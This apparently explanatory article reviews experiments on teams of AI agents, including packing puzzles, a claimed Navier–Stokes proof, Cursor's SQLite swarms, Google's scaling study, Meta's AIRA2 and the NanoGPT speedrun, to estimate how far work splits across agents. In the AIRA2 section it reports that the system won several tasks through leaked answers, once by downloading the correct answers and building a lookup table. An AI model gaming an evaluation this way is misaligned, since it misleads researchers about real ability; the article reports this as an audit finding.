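A lone agent's zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible with a true chance of success of up to about 4.6 per cent. Even at that chance, at least one of five independent agents would finish the game only 21 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, the same total as a team of five. It never got above 10 per cent at any level of LP85, and it never finished a second game, SB26, which teams of five finished in 15 per cent of attempts.

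The teams succeeded in four of the 25 games, and more than 80% of their successes came from LP85 and one other game. A different selection of games would therefore change the figure of 33 agents substantially.

The strongest evidence that teams can reach better results, not only the same results sooner, comes from a packing puzzle. Agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and a perfect score is 1. After three hours, the best of 60 lone Sonnet agents scored 0.883, and the best of 20 teams of three, using the same total agent-hours, scored 0.945. Park and colleagues then let 12 lone agents work for up to 72 hours, and the best scored only 0.891. If the teams' advantage were only speed, three agents would have to be more than 24 times as fast as one. That would put λ at about 2.9 or higher, whereas perfect division of labour gives 1.

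Some of this was luck. Two teams of four that had 72 hours got no further than 0.910, well short of the three-hour record but still ahead of every agent that worked alone.

The log of the record run shows agents building on each other's ideas. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to be useful. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version and tried every orientation of each piece. A third then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best agent working alone had tried the first idea too, but never got as far with it.

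In a third test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked together for 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits, and got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best human version known to Park and colleagues takes 2,461 bytes, and the best of four agents working alone reached 3,160. The team was behind the lone agents for about the first hour and passed the human record after about 20 hours.

### Where communication adds nothing

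These advantages depend on having enough time. When Park and colleagues split one agent's allowance of moves equally among five agents, the team did worse than a single agent in both games they tried. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the same pattern for teams with up to eight hired agents, on research tasks that end in a written report. The teams did worse than one agent when the research phase lasted three minutes, and better when it lasted five, ten or 20. Planning and hiring used up much of the three-minute phase.

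Agents also need to know whether they are making progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, teams of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues think this is because an agent often can't tell which of two unfinished solutions is better, so when agents share their work, bad ideas are as likely to spread as good ones.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act by typing commands. A team with fixed roles did no better than one agent given the same number of calls to the model. With two to three times the computing power, the team only tied the single agent, with both completing 73.9 per cent of the tasks. These chores are short, and a capable agent can do most of them alone, so a team may have had little to add.

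A better model can also remove the teams' advantage. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of their tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams were clearly ahead on two tasks, slightly ahead on a third, and tied with lone agents on three more. On Carleson, where teams using the weaker model had done so well, lone agents led by about a point.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The most famous achievement of an agent team is also among the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove, both in writing and in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down, so that its speed grows without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million in 2000 for settling whether this can happen.

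According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the proof constructs an example in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets up a vortex that tightens and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The official problem allows this kind of solution.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. That is 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, and about 100 years of agent time. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

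On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in October that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

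Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. The solution is therefore probably correct, but the written account of it is unreliable. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the stronger result that a fluid can break down with no outside force. By late November, nobody outside their team had reported checking it.

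Even a flawless proof wouldn't show how much the 10,000 agents contributed. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and he gave most of the credit to the unreleased model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." The newsletter Understanding AI, which reported this quote, suggests he may have meant that a single copy of the model would have found the proof eventually, in which case the extra agents only saved time.

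Brown has spent years on multi-agent systems, so he has no obvious motive to belittle them, although his employer does gain from praise for its new model. His figure is still a judgement and not a measurement. OpenAI made one attempt of this kind, and each claim about it needs a different second attempt:

| A second attempt with | Would test whether |
|---|---|
| 1,000 agents for 88 hours | the other 9,000 were necessary |
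| 10,000 agents that can't communicate | teamwork mattered, or only the number of attempts |
| one agent for a year or more | the team only saved time |
| 10,000 agents running on an older model | the new model made the difference |

These tests also cannot always divide the credit into percentages. If one copy of the new model would have failed, and so would 10,000 copies of the old one, then the success required both the new model and the large team. In that case, it has no clear meaning to say that either one deserves "a tenth of the credit".

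The run on the Euler equations can't serve as the comparison, because the problem was different. OpenAI also tried the model on several other famous problems, which used more than half of all the tokens. One success in several attempts is weak evidence of how reliably such a team would succeed.

### Cursor's coding swarms

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, has described its own large teams of agents in more detail. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports how hundreds of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor gave them no access to the original code, the official tests or the internet. Planner agents split the job into pieces, and worker agents wrote the code.

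Cursor compared an older way of organising its team of agents with a newer one, using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new teams passed between 73 and 85 per cent of SQLite's own tests, and the old ones between 11 and 77 per cent. With the Grok 4.5 model, the old team saved 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one, but most of this work was wasted. Agents kept editing the same files and clashed more than 70,000 times before Cursor stopped the run. They also built three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries, apparently because the planners didn't know about each other's work. The new team had fewer than 1,000 clashes in four hours and passed 80 per cent of the tests.

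Better organisation affected quality as well as speed. In another pair of runs, both teams eventually passed every test, but the old team's database engine took 64,305 lines of code and the new team's took 9,908. A shorter program is usually easier to understand and repair.

Cursor can't say whether one agent would have done as well. It ran two models alone to measure their cost, but graded the results only informally. Lin would expect both to do well, and if he is right, the large team mainly saved time on this task.

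Lin suspects that the benefit comes more from each agent having less to keep track of than from working in parallel. An agent working alone on a large program has to track both the overall design and the line of code in front of it, and tends to lose one or the other. Neither a planner, which never sees the details, nor a worker, which sees only its own piece, has to track both.

Differences in setup may explain why planners succeeded at Cursor while managers failed in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Cursor's agents shared the code and a set of design documents, so they could see each other's work. They were also building a database, which divides naturally into parts, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly set tasks in which every agent was looking for one best solution. The SQLite comparison included no team without planners, so it doesn't show that hierarchy is better.

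### Where the two views stand

In one sense, a group of agents can only save time. A computer could run the three agents of a packing team in turn, one step each, and get the same result in about three times as long. This fits Lin's explanation, since the planner and the workers could take turns too. But the packing agents would still be a team with three separate memories and three different starting ideas, unlike the single agent that worked for 72 hours and got stuck.

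Small teams of agents can reach results that one agent would never reach alone on at least a few tasks, which have a dependable score and which the model usually fails alone. On many easier tasks, one agent may well reach the same results eventually. When larger teams are compared with smaller ones, it looks more likely that extra agents only save time. Scores fell when Wang and colleagues went from 64 agents to 100, and the smaller teams caught up in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5. Nobody has published an experiment in which 1,000 communicating agents reached a result that 100 could not.

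A laboratory can avoid the problems of a very large team by running many small ones, but it then faces the limits of best-of-N again. Going from ten teams of ten agents to 100 teams of ten raises the expected best score by about one standard deviation, and going to 1,000 teams, or 10,000 agents, adds only another 0.7. On Graph Node Classification, these steps would add about eight and six points if scores weren't capped at 100.

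Small teams can also perform about as well as a single agent with a better model. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 83.0 on Graph Node Classification, slightly more than the average team of ten Qwen agents. Such a team costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The ARC-AGI-3 games that lone Sonnet agents failed are now easy for GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory may therefore be able to use a team to get results that a single agent with its current model can't produce, some months before a single agent with a later model can.

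## Which tasks can be split, and which cannot?

Teams of agents filled far more gaps in a mathematical proof than lone agents did, but they did no better on simulated household chores. This is partly because some tasks split better than others. How well a task splits depends mostly on how many of its steps have to wait for earlier ones, how much work it takes to check and merge the partial results, and how much background every worker needs before starting.

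### Two security tasks

Suppose a company wants to find the security flaws in a program with 400 files. An agent needs an hour to plan the search, 15 minutes to read each file, and three hours at the end to remove duplicates and check the findings. One agent would take 104 hours. Reading one file doesn't depend on having read another, so ten agents would take 14 hours and a hundred would take five.

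The company also asks for a practice attack on its own network. The attack has eight stages, and each stage starts from what the previous one obtained. At every stage, an agent spends an hour working out the new situation and then tries up to four ideas, one of which works. Each try takes half an hour. A lone agent needs two and a half tries per stage on average, so the whole attack takes 18 hours. Four agents can try all four ideas at once, which cuts the time to 12 hours, but adding a fifth would not cut it further.

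| Agents | Search: hours | Search: speed-up | Search: λ | Attack: hours | Attack: speed-up | Attack: λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 1 | – | 18 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 29 | 3.6 | 0.92 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 14 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 5 | 21 | 0.66 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.09 |

Both tasks count as cybersecurity, so a rough average like Ord's can hide very different values of λ.

The search splits this well only if each flaw is within a single file. Some flaws arise from the way two files interact, and 400 files form 79,800 pairs. Agents that each read only their own four files will miss nearly all of these flaws, however fast they work.

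### Steps that wait for earlier steps

Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades in distributed systems, groups of computers that share a job by passing messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent teams work in much the same way. Like the computers in such a system, each agent sees only part of the job, works at the same time as the others and sometimes fails. Amdahl's law should therefore limit agent teams too.

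To test this, Mieczkowski and colleagues gave projects of 20 small programming jobs to teams of one to five agents, and decided in advance which agent would do which job. In one version of each project, 18 jobs were independent. In another, ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. They treated these versions as 90, 50 and 20 per cent parallel, for which Amdahl's law limits five agents to speed-ups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times.

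The measured speed-ups followed the predicted order. Teams gained almost nothing on the most serial projects, and on the most parallel ones they were typically about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, which is below the limit. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash agents accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams weren't clearly below the limit.

Dependence between steps affects quality as well as speed. Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of small team. In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and a program joins their outputs at the end. A centralised team has a manager, a decentralised team lets every member talk to every other, and a hybrid team has both. The original version covered nine models and four tests, which across the five arrangements makes 180 configurations (summarised by Kim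 and Liu, 2026, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* on Google's research blog).

Centralised teams did 80.9 per cent better than single agents on questions for a junior financial analyst. On PlanCraft, a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. A later revision added two tests and brought the total to 260 configurations, but hardly changed these results:

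| Test | Tasks a single agent completed | Best kind of team, relative to that | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning) | 57% | −39% | −70% |

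An analyst's question is easy to split. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a manager then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. When a team did this task, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, but looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the agent that did the crafting was needed.

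Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, since the researchers gave the two tests almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42). The smaller room for improvement on PlanCraft, where single agents already did fairly well, doesn't explain it either. Single agents did even better on Workbench, and most teams there performed about as well as a single agent.

The study measured success for a given amount of work, so it doesn't provide a value of λ. The researchers gave a team and a single agent the same total budget of tokens, so each team member had fewer tokens to reason with. Kim and Liu suggest that messages used up the budget PlanCraft teams needed for planning. A company that cared more about time than money could give every member a full budget, which might remove some of the loss.

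### Checking, merging and background

A task whose steps don't depend on each other can still be hard to split if checking the results takes a long time. If each piece of work takes an hour and one person needs three minutes to check it, that person can keep up with 20 workers, and any more would produce work faster than it can be checked. In the file search, more agents could share the checking, but sharing is harder when the checker has to judge how all the pieces fit together.

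Merging can also fail when every piece is correct. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In their system, a planner assigns work to up to five workers, each with its own desktop. In one failed shopping task, the planner told each worker to bookmark the cheapest offer in its own shop, but no agent compared the offers across shops.

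Background reading slows a team in a different way. Suppose a task involves 20 hours of work that splits perfectly, but every worker must first read for two hours. One agent takes 22 hours, ten take four and forty take two and a half. No team can be more than 11 times as fast as one agent, which is the same limit Amdahl's law would give if the reading were serial work. But all forty agents have to do the reading, so the team puts in 100 hours of labour instead of 22. AI agents could have an advantage over people here, because a laboratory can copy an agent that has already done the reading.

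Some background is hard to pass on at all. Yu and colleagues ran their system with only one worker, so nothing ran in parallel, and compared it with the same model working without a planner. The planner wrote each instruction in words and never saw the screen. With the planner, success on spreadsheet tasks rose from 51 to 79 per cent. But success fell from 63 to 46 per cent in the Chrome browser and from 81 to 65 per cent in the image editor GIMP, where each step depends on what the last one did to the screen. In one Chrome task, the worker received more than 4,000 characters of notes on the previous round and still failed.

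Good instructions matter for the same reason. In the full system, each instruction contains all the earlier results that the worker needs. When Yu and colleagues replaced these instructions with simple orders to continue or finish, the success rate on a sample of 51 tasks fell from 39 to 27 per cent.

### How teams lose time

Agents that choose their own jobs without communicating will sometimes choose the same one. If ten agents each pick at random from a list of 20 jobs, they cover about eight different jobs on average, and 20 agents cover only about 13. Agents can prevent this by claiming jobs on a shared list, but they have to exchange messages to keep the list up to date.

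The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. Five agents form ten pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. With a coordinator, a hundred workers need only a hundred lines of communication, although the coordinator may then become the bottleneck. The Google teams were too small to benefit from this. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a decentralised team 26.1 and a centralised team 27.7. Hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and conversations between members, took 44.3 turns and were slightly less successful than either of the other two kinds of team.

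Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated their programming test with teams that had to divide up the jobs themselves. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. These teams sent more messages, and in many rounds an agent used tokens and communicated but finished nothing. The comparison slightly favours the teams with fixed jobs, because the researchers gave them a plan that an agent acting as manager would have needed time to write.

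Conflicting edits caused much of the damage. Two agents would change the same file at once and overwrite each other's work without noticing, or one would replace a file that another agent had finished earlier. Others started a job before the jobs it relied on were done. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 program tests while working, compared with four for teams with fixed jobs.

The computer-use agents had similar trouble with tasks that involved looking things up and writing them into one shared document. The team succeeded at only 10 per cent of these tasks, and its critical path was 59 steps long. A single agent using the same model as the workers succeeded equally often and took 40 steps.

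Teams also wait for their slowest member. If each job has a 10 per cent chance of running very late, a round with five workers has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such job, and a round with 20 has an 88 per cent chance. The planner in the computer-use system couldn't start a new round until every worker had returned.

In self-organised programming teams, the slowest agent finished 1.4 seconds after the average one, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with fixed jobs, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached. Both gaps were short because the jobs were short. Large computing systems often deal with a late job by running a copy on a second machine and using whichever result arrives first.

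Kim and Liu report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The figure of 17.2 estimates, from records of what the agents did, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks in the revised study and single agents failed 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification had no clear effect on success once the researchers allowed for other differences between the teams.

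The independent teams also had an unusual handicap, because the program that combined their outputs did not compare them or select the best one. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against best-of-N.

Two other studies provide better evidence of errors passing from one agent to another. The computer-use team reported success on 111 of the 125 tasks it failed. The most common cause was a mistake by a single worker, such as misreading a number, which the planner couldn't catch because it received only the worker's written summary.

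Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, found something similar in deep research, where a main agent answers a hard question by sending helpers to search the web. Between 10 and 14 per cent of the helpers' reports contained seriously misleading claims, depending on the model's training. These percentages are approximate because another language model judged the reports. A misleading report can delay the main agent more than no report would, because the agent may send out further searches to follow it up.

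The remaining loss comes from agreeing too early, as the groundwater team did when its members copied a colleague's solution within minutes. In the Google study, teams whose members produced very similar output did slightly worse, but the correlation (−0.14) accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in success. The danger probably depends on the task. Agreeing early on a method does little harm to a team reading company filings, but a team looking for a new algorithm may lose its best chance of finding one.

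### Counting steps on the critical path

A record of what every agent did makes it possible to measure how much of a task a team really did in parallel. Yu and colleagues define the degree of parallelism as

parallelism = total steps by all workers / steps on the critical path

A step is one cycle of looking at the screen, deciding and acting. Suppose five workers take 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 steps in one round, and then a single worker takes eight steps to combine their results. The total is 48 steps. The critical path is 12 + 8 = 20 steps, because the combining can't begin until the slowest of the five has finished. The parallelism is 48 / 20 = 2.4, even though the team had five workers.

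Their 233 tasks gave these averages:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Total steps | Steps on the critical path | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts independent | 164 | 74 | 34 | 2.19 |
| Some parts depend on others | 50 | 123 | 54 | 2.28 |
| Serial | 19 | 43 | 40 | 1.09 |

The parallelism of about 2.2 on tasks that could be split is well short of five, and it is measured against an imaginary worker who does everything the team did, one step after another. A real lone agent might do much less, so the figure isn't a speed-up. Across all 233 tasks, the team's critical path averaged 38.7 steps, while a lone agent running the workers' model averaged 36.7. The lone agent often stopped early with a wrong answer, so it is fairer to compare them on tasks that both completed. On those tasks, the team's path was shorter for online shopping (32 steps against 43) but longer for web search (31 against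 26).

Running the same system with different numbers of workers gives a better estimate of λ. On the sample of 51 tasks, one worker needed 60.5 steps on average, three needed 39.0 and five needed 33.3, with nearly the same success rate each time. The speed-ups are 1.55 and 1.82, which give a λ of 0.40 for three workers and 0.37 for five. These figures leave out the planner's time, so the true λ could be lower.

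Wu and colleagues use nearly the same ratio for deep research, but include the main agent's own steps. They call the ratio an idealised speed-up and warn that redundant helpers can inflate it. If five helpers each run the same ten-step search, they take 50 steps in total and their critical path is ten steps long. The ratio for this part of the job is 5, but the answer arrives no sooner than it would with one helper.

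Their results show why the warning matters. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, one version of their model answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly, with an average critical path of 403 steps and a ratio of 1.35. When the researchers trained only the main agent further, the ratio rose to 1.42, which indicates more parallel work, but the critical path grew to 422 steps and accuracy fell to 70.4 per cent. When they trained the main agent and the helpers together, and took into account how useful each helper's report was, the ratio rose to 1.71, the critical path shrank to 244 steps and accuracy reached 73.5 per cent.

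Comparing models leads to the same conclusion. Ling-3-Flash had a high ratio of 1.69 before this training, but helpers lowered its accuracy slightly, from 59 to 58 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a ratio of only 1.39, and helpers raised its accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent.

### Predicting which tasks will split

If a task's properties determine how well it splits, a company should be able to choose the right kind of team in advance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* offers a formula for this, based on factors such as the model's ability, the number of tools the task requires and how well a single agent does. For combinations of model and team that the researchers had not used to fit the formula, it picked the best of the five arrangements 87 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a formula based only on the model's ability and 20 per cent for guessing.

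Kim and Liu describe this as success on unseen tasks, but the held-back combinations came from the same tests as the rest. When the researchers left out a whole test, the formula predicted success rates on it poorly. The original version accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in performance, but the revised version, with six tests, accounts for only 37 per cent. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36 per cent, so the detailed measurements of messages, overlap and errors add very little.

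The most reliable finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. This limits how far the study applies to newer models. Its best models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and the large gain on financial questions came when single agents completed only 35 per cent of them. A model that can answer most of these questions alone probably wouldn't gain as much. It might still finish sooner with help, but the study didn't measure time saved.

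Companies can also leave the choice to the agents. The planner in the computer-use study decided how to divide each task. On serial tasks it used little more than one worker at a time, which is why their parallelism was close to 1. It was less reliable at deciding where to divide tasks. Yu and colleagues traced 20 of the 111 falsely reported successes to a bad division.

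## How far can AI research itself be split?

Only part of AI research is easy to split. A laboratory with enough chips can run a hundred experiments at once, but its researchers often can't choose the next hundred until they have seen the results. Competition for chips also limits research agents much more than it limits agents that search files or repair programs.

Experimenters have tested small groups of research agents on problems with a clear score, and AI companies have published figures on how their own staff use agents. The experiments come closer to measuring λ, but they use far smaller problems than the ones AI laboratories work on.

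### Eight agents with a chip each

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta tested on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model from a dataset. AIRA2 runs up to eight agents, each with its own GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models. A central program stores every solution with its score. Whenever an agent is free, the program gives it a high-scoring solution to improve, or occasionally two to combine.

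The agents don't wait for each other, which saves a lot of time because some experiments are short and others run for up to nine hours. Eight chips therefore ran about eight times as many experiments as one.

A score of 70 means that a solution beat about 70 per cent of the entries on a competition's leaderboard. These are the averages, most with a standard error of 3 to 4 points:

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
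|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight with a newer model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Four agents scored as much after three hours as one agent did after 24. That is a speed-up of 8, so λ is ln 8 / ln 4, or 1.5, which is higher than the 1 that perfect division of labour would give. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single agent tends to get stuck refining one approach, while several agents explore different ones. The errors are large enough that the true λ could be close to 1, which would still be very high.

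Going from four agents to eight added three points after three hours and almost nothing after a day. Higher scores were still possible, since eight agents with a newer version of Google's Gemini model scored about ten points more. The older model probably couldn't generate more good ideas, even with more experiments.

Sharing let the agents get better results than a single agent, rather than just the same results sooner. Eight agents that always started from scratch levelled off after about nine hours, at roughly the score a single agent eventually reached. Reliable scoring mattered just as much. When the agents graded their own solutions, eight of them scored 56.8 after a day, exactly what one agent scored with an independent grader, and they didn't improve over the next two days.

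Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores of one, two, four and eight agents. With N agents, t hours and logarithms to base 10, it reads:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

λ isn't constant under this formula. One agent would need 5.2 hours to match what eight agents achieve in one hour, which gives a λ of 0.79. It would need about 36 hours to match what they achieve in three, which gives a λ of 1.19. The group's advantage grows with time because the lone agent's progress slows so much.

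The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of chip-hours between more agents and longer runs. For 24 chip-hours, the best split is four agents for six hours, and for 192 it is ten agents for about 19 hours. The ten-agent result is somewhat doubtful, because the formula predicts a gain of four points from running eight agents for a day instead of four, but the measured gain was 0.6.

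Each extra agent came with an extra chip, so the experiment measures the combined effect of more agents and more computing power. A laboratory that added agents without adding chips would gain less. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, so the model may have memorised some. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 newer research tasks, but an audit found that five of these wins involved leaked answers or other unfair advantages. On one task, the system had downloaded the correct answers and built a lookup table from them.

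### Sharing findings without thinking alike

AIRA2's agents communicate only through a store of ideas and code. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a more organised team. A leader agent picks researchers with different specialities, and each works on the whole problem instead of a piece of it. The leader reads their reports, gives advice and decides which findings to pass on.

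Zhou and colleagues compared these teams with Codex-Goal, a single coding agent from OpenAI that keeps working towards a set goal. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the newer GPT-6 Astra. The tasks included improving the software that lets a fixed model use a command line, speeding up code for AI chips, and carrying out four small AI research projects.

| Task | Luna alone | Luna team | Astra alone | Astra team |
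|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks solved | 75.3% | 77.5% | 85.4% | 87.6% |
| Chip code: times as fast as the original | 1.74 | 2.30 | 6.28 | 8.59 |
| Training a model on its own outputs (score) | 44.2% | 55.8% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (score) | 11.3 | 35.5 | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| Improving a team of agents (accuracy) | 53.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Choosing training data (error measure, lower is better) | 572 | 423 | 377 | 341 |

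The teams won all 12 comparisons. But on the chip code and the research projects, each team member had as much time as the lone agent (one or two hours), so the teams used more agent-hours. Using a better model often helped more than using a team, with a lone Astra agent beating the Luna team on four of the six measures.

On four of the chip-code tasks, Zhou and colleagues also compared having four agents work independently, share findings, or share findings and take specialist roles. With Astra, sharing alone produced faster code than independent work on all four tasks. With Luna, all three arrangements failed on one task, and sharing alone helped on only one of the other three. In the worst case, sharing alone increased the code's run time from 11.9 milliseconds to 15.6, but adding roles reduced it to 10.5. Sharing with roles gave the fastest code in all seven cases where the agents succeeded.

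One of the team's rules may explain part of this. The leader can send a confirmed finding to any researcher who might use it, but can bring only one other researcher in on an unsolved problem. Otherwise a single puzzling failure could take up the whole team's time. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this rule separately or repeat runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. They also didn't vary the number of researchers or give the lone agent the team's total computing power, so λ can't be estimated from their data.

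### When an agent runs too many jobs at once

A single agent can also work in parallel by starting several experiments and checking on them later, as human researchers routinely do. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 did this badly.

Researchers took five prizewinning or highly rated AI papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an AI agent to invent its own. In the ordinary setup, the agent averaged 39 per cent of the original researchers' score and completed 27 per cent of the smaller tasks within each project. With a tool for running jobs in parallel, it averaged 13 per cent of that score and completed 11 per cent of the tasks.

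In one project, the agent launched three training jobs for simulated robots. Their logs stayed empty, so it assumed they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Its final score was zero. In another project, the agent kept checking a failed job for 22 messages after an error message appeared.

The test had only one parallel run per project, and results varied greatly even in the ordinary setup. On one of the five projects, the parallel run beat the ordinary average. The test also used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, and later models may be much better at keeping track of jobs. The result is best taken as a warning that an agent needs certain skills before parallel work helps it at all.

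Garikaparthi and colleagues also found little variety among the agents' methods in the same study, and this finding may be more lasting. They examined more than 20 attempts at a project on teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, but every method followed the same basic recipe. A laboratory that ran a hundred such agents independently would pay for a hundred versions of roughly one idea. The specialist roles in AREAL-RSI are one attempt to prevent this.

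More ideas wouldn't have been enough, though. Even when the researchers described the removed method's main idea to the agent, the agent's results were worse than those of older methods on the two projects where it got the idea working.

### A chain of 77 records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average record shortened training by about 4 per cent.

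The contest looks purely sequential because each record had to beat the previous one, and some of the improvements did depend on earlier ones. For example, the training code caps certain numbers that the model produces. Record 18 lowered this cap, and record 60 sped up a calculation that uses it, so neither improvement could have been made before someone added the cap.

Other improvements had to wait for work outside the contest. Record 12 made training about 30 per cent faster by switching to a newly released software library. A thousand extra contributors could not have made this improvement sooner unless they had written something similar themselves. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and libraries account for a 6.7-fold gain, compared with 1.6-fold for ideas invented during the contest.

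But many of the improvements affected different parts of the system, such as the model's design, the method for adjusting it during training and the low-level code for the chips. Different people could have worked on these at the same time. Someone would then have had to merge the changes and test them together, because two changes that each save 4 per cent may save less when combined.

Training runs took up very little of the 22 months. Even if every record had needed a 45-minute run, doing them one after another would have taken 58 hours. The rest of the time went on finding ideas, writing code, testing changes that failed and waiting for volunteers to have free time. More researchers could have shortened much of this. The same calculation wouldn't apply to a company's largest training runs, which take far longer.

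We can't infer λ from the contest's history, because it records only successes. Ten people may have tried the same idea and failed, or found the same improvement a day too late, and this duplicated work would not appear in it.

Trammell has proposed an experiment that would provide the missing information. He would give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same amount of time to work on NanoGPT and compare how far each gets. If the experimenters recorded progress throughout, they could calculate λ.

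Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, but their creators haven't said how many agents they used or how many attempts failed. METR judged these four improvements fairly shallow, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones. One of the systems discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months.

In the closest thing to Trammell's test, METR had AI agents make six long attempts to improve on record 78. It varied the model and the spending, but not the number of agents. The improvements that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 claimed were random variation in the timings, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

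METR also interviewed two experienced contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 per cent improvement. The agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,000 at best, enough for an improvement of little more than 1 per cent. Above that, people achieved more for the same money.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to four powerful machines, which they used freely. A version of Trammell's test would therefore have to specify how many machines the agents get. If a hundred agents shared the machines that one agent had used, many would spend their time waiting, and λ would be low. Giving each agent its own machines would raise λ, but it would also make the test more expensive.

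### What AI companies count

AI companies use far more agents than any of these experiments, but they publish measures of activity instead of controlled comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents across its research organisation worked less in total than its human staff until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

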